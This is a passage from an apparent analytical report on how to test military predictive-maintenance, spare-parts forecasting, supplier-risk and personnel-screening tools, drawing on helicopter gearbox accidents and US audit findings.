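The tool classifies 948 pumps correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. A tool that never raised an alarm would miss every failure but still classify 990 pumps correctly, for an accuracy of 99%. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for rare failures, and a tester should ask for three other figures: the share of failures caught (80%), the share of sound pumps flagged (5%) and the share of alarms that are right (8 of 58, or 14%).

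A supplier may quote only the first two, but the tester can calculate the third. If *b* is the share of parts that will fail, *d* the share of failures caught and *f* the share of sound parts flagged, then

share of alarms that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Healthy pumps outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate (*f*) produces many false alarms. That rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half the alarms to be correct.

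A tool whose alarms are mostly false can still be worth having. Suppose that each removal costs $20,000 and each failure in service costs $500,000. Without the tool, the 10 failures cost $5 million. With it, two failures and 58 removals cost $2.16 million. But if a failure costs only $100,000, the tool raises the total from $1 million to $1.36 million. Because the tool takes 58 removals to prevent eight failures, it pays for itself only when a failure costs more than about seven times as much as a removal. A cheap inspection before each removal would improve these figures. When a failure could kill people, the office has to set the threshold on safety grounds.

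The 80% figure is also less certain than it looks. If it comes from a supplier's test in which the tool caught eight of 10 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### Two gearboxes that gave no adequate warning

Two civil helicopter accidents show how condition monitoring can miss a fatal fault. The monitoring on board consisted of detectors for metal particles in the oil and a Health and Usage Monitoring System (HUMS), which tracked vibration. None of it was machine learning.

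On 1 April 2009, a Super Puma helicopter (G-REDL) was flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. Everyone on board died. Jarvis and Sleight (2011), in *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma*, attribute the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of eight gears that circle a central gear.

The vibration data had shown no unusual trend. The investigators then asked GE Aviation to run the data through a newer method, which builds a model of normal vibration from a whole fleet and looks for departures from it. This method is closer to what a modern predictor does and had outperformed the older analysis in trials. It also found no sign of the failing gear, whose readings were well within the fleet's normal range. HUMS took its last reading of that stage of the gearbox more than half an hour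 before the first audible change, so nobody knows whether the vibration changed at the very end.

One warning was a metal particle that engineers found on the detector 36 flying hours before the accident. They took it for silver or cadmium plating. They discussed the gearbox with the manufacturer by phone and email, but the manufacturer's staff understood that the particles came from a different part of it. Nobody opened the section that held the cracked gear. HUMS had also recorded 667 particle warnings the day before the engineers found the particle, but the ground computer did not alert the operator because someone had not closed down the data card correctly. The investigators could not explain why there were so many warnings. A test of the whole system would have to check that an alarm reaches a person who knows how to respond.

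A related helicopter, LN-OJF, crashed near Turøy in Norway on 29 April 2016, killing all 13 people on board. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) describes how the same type of gear had broken. This time no monitoring system gave any warning, and the investigators found no malfunction in the particle detector. The crack grew mostly below the surface and shed little metal, and the detection system caught only 12% of particles from that section of the gearbox. If each particle had an independent 12% chance of being caught, the gear would have had to shed 24 particles for a 95% chance of at least one detection.

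*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues about military AI in general that evidence about one kind of system does not automatically apply to another. A learned model might well improve on fixed alarm thresholds. But if a fault does not change the readings, no model can find it in them.

A tester can check for this before anyone builds a model by seeing whether the signal changed in past cases of the fault. Jarvis and Sleight reported such a review for planet gears on G-REDL's type. It covered every case of spalling, or flaking metal, on the bearing surface inside the gear known up to August 2010. None showed a change in vibration, and mechanics had rejected all the gears because of metal debris. That result alone would be enough to reject a predictor that relied on the same vibration data to find this fault.

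Sometimes no better sensor is available. The Accident Investigation Board Norway cautioned that it might not be possible to design an effective enough warning system for such parts. Safety then has to depend on other protections, such as a stronger design or a shorter permitted life. After the LN-OJF accident, the safety measures included a reduced life limit and the removal of gears with one supplier's bearings.

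### Removed parts hide their outcomes

In the pump example, mechanics remove 58 pumps that have not yet failed. If the database records them all as failures, every alarm looks right and the tool's detection rate appears to be 97%. If the database records them as "no failure", every alarm looks false.

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Defense's Implementation of Predictive Maintenance Strategies* (2022) found that DoD had no standard supply code for parts removed because of a forecast before they failed, so its records did not separate them from parts that had failed. Officials agreed to create a code and a new condition tag, and expected to finish by December 2022. Anyone testing a tool should check that mechanics use such a code and that records from before its introduction are kept separate from later ones.

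A code shows why a part came off, but somebody still has to take the part apart to see whether the alarm was right. A useful teardown needs some preparation:

- The office decides beforehand what counts as a correct alarm, such as a crack of a certain length or wear beyond the limit in the manual.
- The workshop also receives parts that the tool did not flag and that came off for other reasons. These show how many faults it missed.
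- The inspectors do not know which parts the tool flagged.
- The inspection method can reveal the fault in question. A crack below the surface may require cutting the part open or a three-dimensional X-ray.

The helicopter cases show why the inspection method matters. In 2005 a laboratory examined a planet gear removed from service with spalling, but missed a crack in it. Jarvis and Sleight thought that finding the crack might have led to action four years before G-REDL crashed, and their report recommended examining rejected parts more fully. But the Accident Investigation Board Norway found that Airbus Helicopters, the manufacturer, had not cut open any of the second-stage planet gears scrapped at overhaul, so nobody knows how many had hidden cracks like the one in LN-OJF.

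Teardown results must also reach the people who maintain the model. During the British trials of the fleet-based method, GE Aviation could not get any workshop reports on gearboxes that operators had removed for unusual vibration or metal debris. Its researchers said the lack of feedback was seriously holding back their work.

Even a good teardown shows a part's current condition but not how much longer it would have lasted. A worn bearing might have had another 500 hours left. Where it is safe, the workshop can run a few flagged parts on a test stand until they fail.

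Early removal also distorts what a model learns about old parts. Fewer than 10% of the second-stage planet gears in these helicopters reached their planned operating time, because inspectors rejected the rest for damage such as dents, corrosion and pitting. A model of how gears behave late in life would therefore learn from the few that passed inspection. This survivor bias can make old gears look safer than they are.

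Statisticians reduce the problem by recording only that a removed part had not failed by, say, 2,000 hours. But their standard methods assume that removed parts were no closer to failure than similar parts left in service. That assumption is doubtful when inspectors remove the parts that look worst, so the tester still needs teardowns.

### Too few disasters to learn from

Catastrophic failures are too rare for testers to measure a tool's detection rate from actual cases. If only two failures are known and the tool would have caught both, testers can be 95% confident only that it catches more than 22% of such failures. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, the tool would have to catch 29 failures out of 29.

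Replaying known failures is still worthwhile because it can expose a tool that does not work. The tester removes the chosen failures from the model's training data, freezes the model, and feeds it the old readings day by day, as they would have arrived. The tester also replays healthy aircraft from the same months, since a tool that raises alarms on everything will catch every failure.

A replay can also show whether the fault lay in the data or in how people used them. In December 1980 a Puma helicopter crashed in Brunei after a similar gearbox failure, killing all 12 people on board. Maintenance staff had been sending oil samples for analysis, but the programme had not given the operator useful or timely results. Analysts later processed results from the weeks before the crash by the Royal Air Force's methods and found that a timely warning had been possible. The G-REDL replay, by contrast,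 found nothing in the vibration data, and Jarvis and Sleight recommended adding another source of evidence, such as analysis of debris in the oil. The manufacturer had stopped supporting laboratory oil analysis in 1986.

The score must reflect when the alarm comes. HUMS recorded four particle warnings in the final minutes of G-REDL's last flight, but that model could not show them to the crew. A tester who counted any alarm before the failure as a success would have given the system a perfect score. Before the replay, the office should decide how much notice it needs to land the aircraft, inspect it and get a replacement part. In LN-OJF, the cracks took at most 260 flying hours to grow to failure, and possibly far fewer.

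Milder faults can add to the evidence. Second-stage planet gears on the two helicopter models had 29 recorded cases of spalling between 2001 and 2016. But a tool that recognises those cases could still miss the next catastrophic failure, because the LN-OJF gear broke after shedding much less metal than engineers expected.

Engineers can also damage a part deliberately and run it on a test rig. The test needs to cover the sensors and the alarm as well as the part. After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer began tests to study how the gear had failed, but those tests were not set up to fully measure the particle detector's performance. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway, engineers did not properly understand that performance until after the second crash.

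### Peacetime data and wartime use

In war, aircraft may fly longer, carry more and go without routine repairs, which can change how parts wear out. The EC 225, the model that crashed in Norway, put a greater load on its planet gears than G-REDL's model did, and the manufacturer reduced their operating limit from 6,600 to 4,400 hours. A failure predictor trained on data from lighter use would need a new test before anyone relied on it for heavier use.

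More failures also mean more misses, even if the tool works as well as before. If 30 of the 1,000 pumps fail instead of 10, a tool that catches 80% of failures misses six instead of two. If its detection rate also falls to 60% under the new conditions, it misses 12. In both cases the share of alarms that are correct rises, to 33% in the first, so a manager who watches only that figure would think the tool had improved.

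The way a developer divides the data can hide this weakness. Many developers assign readings at random, perhaps 80% to training and 20% to testing. If a gearbox produced 100 readings before it failed, about 80 go into training and 20 into the test. The model can then score well by recognising that gearbox, without having learned any general sign of failure.

A split by date is a fairer test. For example, the developer trains the model on data up to the end of 2023, adjusts it on data from 2024 and tests it once on data from 2025. All the readings from one part should stay on the same side of the split, so the tester may also need to set aside whole aircraft. To approximate wartime conditions, the tester can hold back the data from a past deployment or large exercise and report those results separately. Sensor data may arrive late or not at all during such periods. Navy officials told GAO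 that ships had limited bandwidth for sending data ashore, and Army aviation officials said they had too few portable computers to copy data from their aircraft. A simple test is to delete a week of readings and check whether the tool reports missing data or keeps showing a low risk.

These tests do not prove that a tool will work in a war unlike anything in its data. The test report should therefore state the conditions tested, such as up to 40 flying hours per aircraft a month in temperate climates, and commanders should treat forecasts outside those conditions as untested.

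### Running the tool without acting on it

When it is safe to risk a part failing, a shadow test avoids much of the difficulty. The pumps in the example would qualify if each aircraft had a reliable backup. In this test, the office stores the dated forecasts but doesn't show them to the mechanics, who would otherwise probably inspect the flagged pumps more closely and remove some of them early.

The test has to run long enough to include a useful number of failures. If each pump flies 25 hours a month, 1,000 pumps will produce about 30 failures in a year. If the tool catches 24 of them, its true detection rate is probably between 61% and 92%, a much narrower range than 10 failures would give. Some pumps will reach their scheduled removal before they fail, and the workshop should take apart a sample of those.

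Ignoring the tool's alarms during a shadow test is too dangerous for a main rotor gearbox, so the evidence has to come from replays of past data, test rigs and teardowns. The tool can still run in the background on such parts if a qualified engineer sees every serious alarm and can act on it. Any part removed because of an alarm then goes to the workshop, and the removal does not count as a success until somebody has inspected the part.

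The Navy's first trial of predictive maintenance aboard a ship was nearly an unplanned shadow test, because the crew did not act on the tool's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a later trial on the same ship, with corrected algorithms and some coaching, the crew acted on more prompts. This increase shows that they trusted the tool more, but not how many prompts were right. Ignored prompts can provide better evidence, because the part stays in place and the crew can learn whether it fails. However, these prompts are not a random sample, since people tend to ignore the least believable ones.

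### What the US services did with their forecasts

The DoD Inspector General had planned to check whether selected predictive maintenance projects met their cost and availability goals. The auditors had to change the question because no service had fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system by June 2022, almost 20 years after DoD's first policy on it. Full implementation would have meant replacing parts based on forecasts regularly, and not only in tests and pilot projects.

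By January 2022 the Air Force was using its forecasting software to track 16 types of aircraft and other systems, and it produced monthly reports on how many parts mechanics had removed because of a forecast. These reports count removals rather than correct forecasts, so a tool that flags hundreds of sound parts would do well on them.

Mechanics were often unwilling to replace a part that still worked. Officials described this as a cultural problem, and training may help. But in the pump example six out of seven alarms are false, so a mechanic would have good reason to doubt them. Units also lacked spare parts to replace those they removed early.

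In December 2022 GAO found that the services generally had no measures designed to show whether predictive maintenance worked. Army officials said they could give examples of success but did not have the data to show cause and effect. The Navy was the exception, aiming to reduce repairs after a breakdown to 20% of all maintenance on its F/A-18 fighters and to increase the share of predictive maintenance.

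That goal is flawed because false alarms help to meet it. In the pump example, breakdowns fall by 80%, from 10 to two, but mechanics replace 60 pumps instead of 10. The Navy has since adopted broader measures, including the hours of scheduled and unscheduled maintenance per flying hour, which would show at least some of that extra work.

Progress elsewhere has been slow. GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open in January 2026. The open ones include calls for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to develop measures and regularly monitor results. The Army expected to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force had promised its measures by December 2025 but had not told GAO whether it met that date.

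### Forty per cent less than what?

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the DoD office that brings in commercial technology, reported the best-known gain. Its *C3.ai, Inc. — Predictive Maintenance* credits the company's software with 40% less unscheduled maintenance on selected Air Force subsystems, but gives no baseline, comparison group or method. The services have published other results that raise similar questions.

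| Reported gain | Source | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force: 40% less unscheduled maintenance on high-priority aircraft subsystems | DIU | Did total maintenance fall too? |
| Army: 24% fewer severe malfunctions in flight | DIU | Did the aircraft fly as much, on similar missions? |
| Marine Corps: 32% less downtime for amphibious vehicles after 18 months | GAO | What happened to similar vehicles without the tool? |
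| Navy: about 80% fewer episodes in which lack of oxygen or a pressure problem impaired a pilot | GAO | What else did the Navy change on those aircraft? |

Testing a tool on the worst-performing parts can show an improvement even if the tool has no effect. Air Force officials told GAO that they chose components partly by looking at the "top degraders", the ones most responsible for keeping aircraft from flying. Suppose 100 subsystems are equally reliable and each needs an average of 10 unscheduled repairs a year. By chance, the worst five in a given year will need about 17 each. The next year they will probably return to about 10, a fall of roughly 40%, even if nobody does anything. Real subsystems differ in reliability, so the effect would usually be smaller. A before-and-after figure for selected subsystems is therefore weak evidence, though the Air Force's gain may still be real.

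Savings figures also need a breakdown. Air Force officials said predictive maintenance on eight C-5 cargo aircraft had eliminated 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance and avoided $1.2 million in costs. That is more than $14,000 an hour, so the total must include much more than mechanics' wages. C3 AI's claim that its system could raise aircraft availability by "up to 25%" describes a potential gain rather than a measured one.

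Army officials told GAO that sensors on an Apache helicopter had detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within hours. A workshop can confirm such a fault by opening the gearbox, so cases like this are good evidence that monitoring sometimes works. Without a count of the misses and false alarms, they cannot show how often it works.

To measure the gain properly, an air force could introduce the tool on randomly chosen aircraft and compare them with the rest over the same months. For every 1,000 flying hours, it would count breakdowns, cancelled missions, parts removed, and removed parts that turned out to be sound. The services tend to introduce these tools in stages anyway, so the comparison need not cause much delay.

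The Air Force can still do this. As of August 2026, officials said most of its AI projects for maintenance and sustainment were experiments or market research, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Some forecasting software is in regular use, including on T-38 trainer and C-130 transport engines. Brigadier General William Ottati, who manages the service's transport and tanker programmes, said he was asking suppliers which data they used and how they dealt with bad data. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees bombers, expected AI maintenance tools to reach the B-52 within a year. If the Air Force chooses at random which B-52s get them first, it can use the rest as the comparison group that the 40% figure lacks.

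## Testing forecasts of spare parts and supplier risk

A failure predictor estimates whether a particular gearbox will break. A demand forecast estimates how many gearboxes a base or depot will need, but not which aircraft will need them. Supply staff use the forecast to decide what to buy. If it is too low, nobody notices until a mechanic asks for a part that isn't in stock.

### From a forecast to a stock level

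Forecasters often describe demand for spares with a Poisson distribution, which applies when failures happen independently and at a steady average rate. If a squadron needs λ parts a month on average, the chance that *s* spares will be enough is

*P* = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λˢ/*s*!).

Suppose a squadron needs two hydraulic pumps a month on average and holds four. The sum in brackets is 7 and e⁻² is about 0.135, so the chance of having enough is 0.95. If wartime flying raises the average need to four a month, the chance falls to 0.63.

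| With four spares | Average need of 2 | Average need of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they are enough | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Expected shortfall, in pumps | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| Chance that the squadron needs a fifth | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Doubling the demand makes the expected shortfall about 10 times as large. The squadron would need seven spares to get back to 0.95.

The stock record cannot reveal the problem, because it compares the four pumps in stock with a requirement of four that came from the forecast. Even in the first month of war, the squadron has a 63% chance of not running out of pumps. But if it needs 20 types of part like this one, and they fail independently, war cuts the chance that none runs out from about one in three to less than one in 10,000.

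The US Air Force sends units out with readiness spares packages, which are kits meant to make them self-sufficient for 30 days. It chooses the contents with software called the aircraft sustainability model (ASM), which the Logistics Management Institute (LMI) created in the 1970s. Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024) describes four steps:

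1. ASM uses a Poisson distribution to predict how many of each part will fail at a base in 30 days.
2. It compares the failures with the stock on the shelf to estimate backorders, which are requests that supply staff cannot fill at once.
3. It estimates how many aircraft those backorders will ground.
4. It ranks parts by how much one more of each would increase the number of available aircraft, which produces a shopping list.

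An error in the first step also distorts the list of parts to buy. A planner who thinks the average need is two pumps will put the chance of using a fifth at 5%, when in wartime it is 37%, and may buy something else instead.

### RAND's test on the A-10C

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested whether machine learning could improve the failure predictions used to stock these kits. The RAND researchers trained several models on historical data for the A-10C attack aircraft and compared their performance with ASM's.

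ASM's method predicted failures poorly for many parts. The AI model predicted them better and was much more cost-effective as a result. But the researchers found that updating the existing method with historical data could bring it quite close to the AI model. Much of the improvement therefore came from better use of data and did not require machine learning. The study's summary gives no figures for these differences, so a buyer cannot use it to decide how much a new model is worth.

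Much of the analysts' work was extracting records from Air Force maintenance systems, through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, and then cleaning them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI was practical only as a proof of concept until the Air Force built a better way to collect the data. They expected any extension to other aircraft to happen one part at a time.

They also recommended using AI only for failure analysis and leaving ASM to choose which parts go from which depot to which base. Splitting the failures among depots and bases would leave too few in each place for a model to learn from. If a fleet has 60 failures a year, an estimate of its yearly average is typically off by about 13%. With 12 bases, each would average five failures, and the estimate for each base would typically be off by about 45%.

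AI could not make up for the scarcity of wartime data either. The researchers were unsure whether kits designed from peacetime data would be adequate in war, and found that AI could not estimate truly rare failures, which war might make more common. For parts that fail this rarely, they suggested penalising the model more heavily for predicting too few failures, using a Poisson distribution to over-predict, or predicting the time until a part fails. They also noted that regular retraining would let a model adapt during a war. Retraining would improve later kits, but not the one a unit has to rely on for its first 30 days.

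Even ordinary military flying can make a forecast wrong. The KC-46 tanker is based on Boeing's 767 airliner, but its parts have failed more often than expected because the military version is flown harder. The Air Force also planned for the wrong number of parts, according to a GAO report covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine in June 2026. The RAND study is nearly three years old, but its advice to experiment is still relevant because most of the Air Force projects that DefenseScoop covered had not moved past experimentation.

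### When forecasting zero gives the lowest error

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and stores spare parts for all the US military services. It commissioned a study from LMI, *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (2020), in which Posadas, Kruger and colleagues tried to predict orders for parts of a generator unit on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. They used orders from 2009 to 2018 and tested the models on roughly the last 20 months. They forecast orders eight months ahead to allow for the time DLA needs to obtain parts.

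Squadrons rarely order most of these parts. Of the 330 that DLA was forecasting, 271 had no orders on roughly 99% of days. Posadas and colleagues tried five simple models on one seldom-ordered part, and the model with the lowest average error predicted zero demand every month. They called such a model useless because it doesn't help anyone decide how many parts to stock.

They therefore concentrated on the 11 most frequently ordered parts. In the results table, simple methods such as a moving average of past orders did best for eight of the 11, although the paper's text says nine. Nearly all the models forecast too few orders.

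The report, as written, also misreads a statistical test of whether demand was stable over time. It treats p-values above 0.05 as evidence of stability, but in this test they mean only that the researchers could not rule out instability. Elsewhere the report says demand rose over the decade, which may help explain why models trained on earlier years underestimated it.

Machine learning did better at forecasting how many maintenance jobs the generator would need, because jobs are much more frequent than orders for any one part. A planner could then estimate the parts needed by multiplying the forecast number of jobs by the average number of parts per job, as long as that average does not change.

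### The Army's 20%

The forecasts that AI tools might replace are often poor. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2010) cited problems with forecasting demand for spares as one reason DoD's supply chain was a high-risk area. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023) found that the forecasts the Army sent to DLA, which were produced by conventional software, were only 20% accurate on average in fiscal year 2021.

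The forecast was much closer in total than it was for individual parts. The Army forecast $339 million of parts, about 19% more than the $284 million it ordered. But it did not order $202 million of the parts it had forecast, and it ordered $148 million of parts it had not forecast. Together these errors came to $350 million, more than the value of everything it ordered.

DLA calculates accuracy for each part as

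accuracy = 1 − |forecast − orders| / (the larger of the two).

A forecast of four parts scores 25% if the order is for one, and so does a forecast of one if the order is for four, although the second error could ground three aircraft. A score of 100% is not a realistic target, because orders vary by chance. If demand follows a Poisson distribution with an average of two parts a month, correctly forecasting two every month would score only 59% on average. Depot staff told the auditors that they did not know what a good or bad score looked like.

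The auditors examined four parts in detail. One was a shock absorber housing for the Abrams tank, for which the depot at Anniston had forecast 415 orders and placed 232. A fault in a parts list had caused the software to multiply one of its calculations by nine. Depot staff thought the error dated from March 2019. They acknowledged it in January 2022, after the auditors asked, so it took almost three years to detect. The same fault affected 32 other items and overstated the forecasts by $7.4 million. The Defense Logistics Agency bought $517,831 too much of one item.

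DLA's software flagged the housing forecast for review in nine months of fiscal year 2021. Depot staff responded by comparing the forecast with the planning system that had generated it, so the numbers matched. DLA accepted the depot's answer in seven of the nine months. An independent check would have counted the housings on a tank. In 2014, the DoD Inspector General had recommended controls to ensure that correct parts lists were used.

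An Army official objected that the audit did not allow enough for changes in requirements. The objection has some merit, since no model can foresee every cut to a repair programme. But the depot blamed such cuts in only one sampled case, where they explained 68 of the 206 blade sheaths it had forecast but not ordered.

### How orders mislead a model

DLA scores forecasts against orders, which can differ from what depots need. In 2021, the Corpus Christi depot expected to need 162 spindle bearing assemblies for Black Hawk helicopters. It ordered none because DLA had none to supply. Staff instead built about 117 from smaller parts, adding about $2.8 million in costs over almost three years.

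The depot's forecast was 0% accurate by DLA's formula but 72% accurate when measured against the 117 assemblies that staff built. A model trained on the orders would predict no demand for the part from the depot, and a planner who followed that prediction would prolong the shortage.

This feedback loop can also develop gradually. Suppose units need an average of four filters a month, DLA stocks four, and staff record only the requests they can fill. Recorded demand averages 3.2 because it can never exceed four. If DLA responds by stocking only three, recorded demand falls to 2.7. The forecasts agree reasonably well with the records throughout, while units go without more and more of the filters they need.

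Substitutions distort the records of two parts. If a mechanic fits a newer valve because the usual one is out of stock, the records show demand falling for the usual valve and rising for the newer one. Hoarding makes the model forecast too much demand at first and too little later. For example, a unit that uses five filters a month may order 10 after a late delivery, then stop ordering when its cupboard is full.

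Order histories can reveal some of this behaviour. Posadas and colleagues checked whether planners rushed to spend leftover money at the end of a budget quarter. They found little sign of this for the generator parts. Orders rose significantly in three of 40 quarters, and chance would produce about two.

To weaken the loop, supply staff need to record unfilled requests, substitutions, parts built locally and parts taken from other aircraft. If an item was out of stock for some of a month, the model should treat that month's orders as a minimum estimate of demand. Data on actual use also help. If a unit normally reorders 100 filters at a time but its use has halved, DLA can reduce its purchases before the next expected order fails to arrive.

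### How to test a demand forecast

A tester needs the forecasts as they stood on the day planners used them. The Army's planning system kept changing its data without saving earlier versions, so the auditors could not establish why the forecasts had been wrong. Saving a dated copy of the forecasts every month, with the parts lists and repair plans they were based on, takes little effort and makes later testing possible.

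The tester can then replay past periods, as with a failure predictor. Forecasters call this backtesting. The periods should include surges, such as a deployment, a large exercise or a sudden evacuation. If parts take eight months to arrive, a forecast for a deployment that began in September can use data only up to the previous December. The tester corrects the order data for unmet requests where possible, then works out what the unit would have had on its shelves if it had followed the forecast and counts the shortages.

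If the records contain no suitable surge, the tester can raise average demand by 50%, 100% and 200% and list the parts that run out first. Planners can then see which stocks depend most on peacetime assumptions. The test does not predict wartime demand, and real surges do not affect every part equally, so planners can ask maintainers whether those parts wear out faster in combat.

The tool also has to beat a simple baseline over the same periods. Reasonable choices are a moving average and the existing software with updated data. Without the update, the office may credit AI with a gain it could have gotten just by updating the data, as the A-10C study suggests. Another useful baseline is DLA's forecast from past demand, which DoD officials judged in 2020 to be more accurate than the forecasts the services submitted.

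The comparison should use the cost of shortages and surpluses, because the wrong tool can have the lower average error. Suppose a squadron needs three of a certain part in each of two months of the year and none in the other 10. An unused spare costs $1,000 a month to hold, and each missing part costs $20,000 in lost flying.

| Spares available each month | Average error, in parts | Cost over the year |
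|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $120,000 |
| 1 | 1.2 | $90,000 |
| 3 | 2.5 | $30,000 |

The forecast with the lowest average error is the most expensive to follow. Stocking three parts is cheapest if a missing part costs more than five times as much as holding an unused one for a month. Offices may find it hard to price a grounded aircraft, but they can try several prices and see whether the ranking of the forecasts changes. They can also report how many aircraft are grounded under each forecast on the same budget.

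### The Marine Corps "logistics decision engine"

To find out whether a deployed unit has everything it needs, Marine planners search several databases and build a spreadsheet, which can take days. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, is testing whether software called Manifest can do this within hours and compare possible plans by their effects on readiness, cost and risk (Defense One, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*, 2026). In August 2026, the supplier, Tagup, announced a change to its $2.1 million contract to cover this work. A few Marine units were already using Manifest on a smaller scale.

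Tagup's platform holds data on over 4 million vendors and 16 million parts, according to the company's chief executive, Jon Garrity. It connects these with stocks and repair requests, and planners can ask it questions in plain language. Garrity argues for it on the grounds that headquarters have rarely used detailed repair records to plan for a whole theatre.

Tagup said its use in medical logistics had cut purchasing costs by 25% and the amount of materiel handled by 30%, "with no compromise to readiness". The savings may be real, but readiness in quiet months is weak evidence that the remaining stock is enough. In the pump example, cutting the stock by 25%, from four pumps to three, lowers the chance of having enough from 0.95 to 0.86 in peacetime and from 0.63 to 0.43 in wartime. Either stock would be enough for the squadron in most peacetime months.

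The command could run Manifest as a shadow test beside the planners' spreadsheets, save both sets of forecasts, and later compare them with what each unit used and what it ran out of. It should also check a random sample of the vendor delivery times listed in Manifest against actual deliveries. If Manifest lists a valve as available in two weeks and it takes six months, a plan that depends on it may look feasible when it isn't.

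Other projects will need similar tests. In June 2026, DEFCON AI announced a five-year, $115 million prototype agreement for Marine Corps logistics. DIU and its partners have chosen Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs to supply AI for the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools*.

### Suppliers that nobody flagged

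DLA uses several models to identify suppliers that may provide counterfeit, substandard or overpriced items. Roberts (2025), DLA's chief information officer, reports in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* that these models had analysed 43,000 vendors and identified more than 19,000 as potentially high-risk. Roberts also describes a case in which information from the models triggered an investigation. The supplier had claimed that parts for US weapon systems were made domestically when they came from Turkey, and a suspect pleaded guilty.

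That case is good evidence that the models can provide a useful lead, but it does not show how well they separate bad suppliers from good ones, because they flagged 44% of all vendors. If 2% of the 43,000 vendors, or 860, were bad, flagging 44% at random would catch about 380 of them.

The other 24,000 or so vendors are harder to judge. If staff investigate only flagged suppliers, a bad supplier with a low risk score keeps delivering, and its clean file seems to confirm the score. Flagged suppliers get more inspections, which find more faults and seem to confirm their scores too. The existing records may not correct this bias. *Pentagon Must Improve Oversight of Defective Spare Parts*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, describes an Inspector General finding that DLA had not properly accounted for defective parts or made sure that staff removed them from the supply system.

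A tester therefore needs an audit sample of unflagged suppliers, investigated as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Investigators need to check factory records and certificates as well as measure the parts, because a part made in the wrong country can have exactly the right dimensions. By the audit-sample formula, even if investigators found nothing wrong at 299 randomly chosen suppliers, as many as 240 unflagged companies could still have detectable problems.

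The tester can also plant known bad suppliers. One way is to take companies that courts later convicted or DoD later banned, remove everything recorded after the first suspicion, and mix their files with those of ordinary companies. Another is to invent suppliers with warning signs, such as an address shared with a banned firm, and add them to a separate copy of the database so nobody can place a real order with them.

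Testers need to compare the results with chance. If the models flag 44% of ordinary vendors, random flagging at that rate would catch about nine of 20 planted suppliers, and would catch 13 or more about one time in 20. Even if the models caught all 20, the test would cover only the kinds of fraud that investigators already know about, so planting suppliers cannot replace the random audit.

False alarms also need checking, because avoiding a good supplier can create a shortage. Roberts cited a GAO finding that over 90% of the strategic materials for which DoD identified a shortfall in fiscal year 2023 had one domestic supplier or none. Before DLA rejects a sole supplier because of its risk score, someone should verify the reason for the flag and find out how long it would take to replace the supplier.

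## Testing tools that screen people for promotion and assignment

Testing a personnel tool requires evidence about the people it screened out, just as testing a supplier-risk model requires investigating suppliers that nobody flagged. People who are screened out never get the chance to show how well they would have done.

### Where a tool can enter a selection board

A selection board is a panel of senior personnel who read the files of everyone eligible for a rank or a command and recommend who should get it. Each file records the person's assignments and training and includes the evaluation reports supervisors have written over that person's career. *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), describes how boards differ between services. Air Force board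 members each score a file from 1 to 10 without conferring, and discuss it if their scores differ by more than two points. On Navy boards, one member reads the file in detail and briefs the others.

A tool can take over several parts of this work, and the chance that someone notices an error depends on which part.

| What the tool does | Possible error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Checks eligibility | Overlooks a course certificate | The candidate, if someone explains the rejection |
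| Summarises the file | Leaves out an important assignment | A board member who opens the full file |
| Scores the file | Gives a strong record a low score | A board member who reads it and disagrees |
| Removes the file | Treats a strong candidate as uncompetitive | Nobody on the board |

Suppose a tool removes 1,000 of 5,000 files before the board meets, and the board would have selected 2% of the people removed. Those 20 people lose their chance, but the board still fills every place with others, so the number of promotions looks normal. The personnel database then lists the 20 people the tool removed as not selected, so retraining the tool on those records reinforces its errors.

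### What the Army automates

In 2023 the US Army's Human Resources Command used a tool called AutoCSL to decide which officers to invite to the Command Assessment Program, where they compete to command a battalion. DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations for battalion* (2023) describes the process:

1. The developers collected about 300,000 past evaluation reports.
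2. They kept three items from each: the senior rater's short narrative, and the boxes in which the rater and the senior rater ranked the officer. A senior rater may put no more than 49% of officers in the top box.
3. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to predict the score a human reader would give.
4. The tool scored the eligible officers' files overnight and produced a ranked list.
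5. The next morning, the Army's branches, such as infantry and military intelligence, checked the list and could nominate officers it had missed. Army leaders made just over a dozen substitutions.

With AutoCSL, the work took less than 18 hours, compared with up to eight weeks for a human board. AutoCSL scored 96.4% of evaluations within half a point of the human score, but that figure means little without the scale and the spread of scores. If human readers gave 90% of reports between three and four points, a tool that gave every report 3.5 would be within half a point 90% of the time. Errors can also add up across an officer's file. If a file contains 10 reports, and each has an independent 3.6% chance of an error larger than half a point, about 31% of files would contain at least one such error. Some of these errors will cancel out, but one could prevent an officer near the cut-off from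 being invited.

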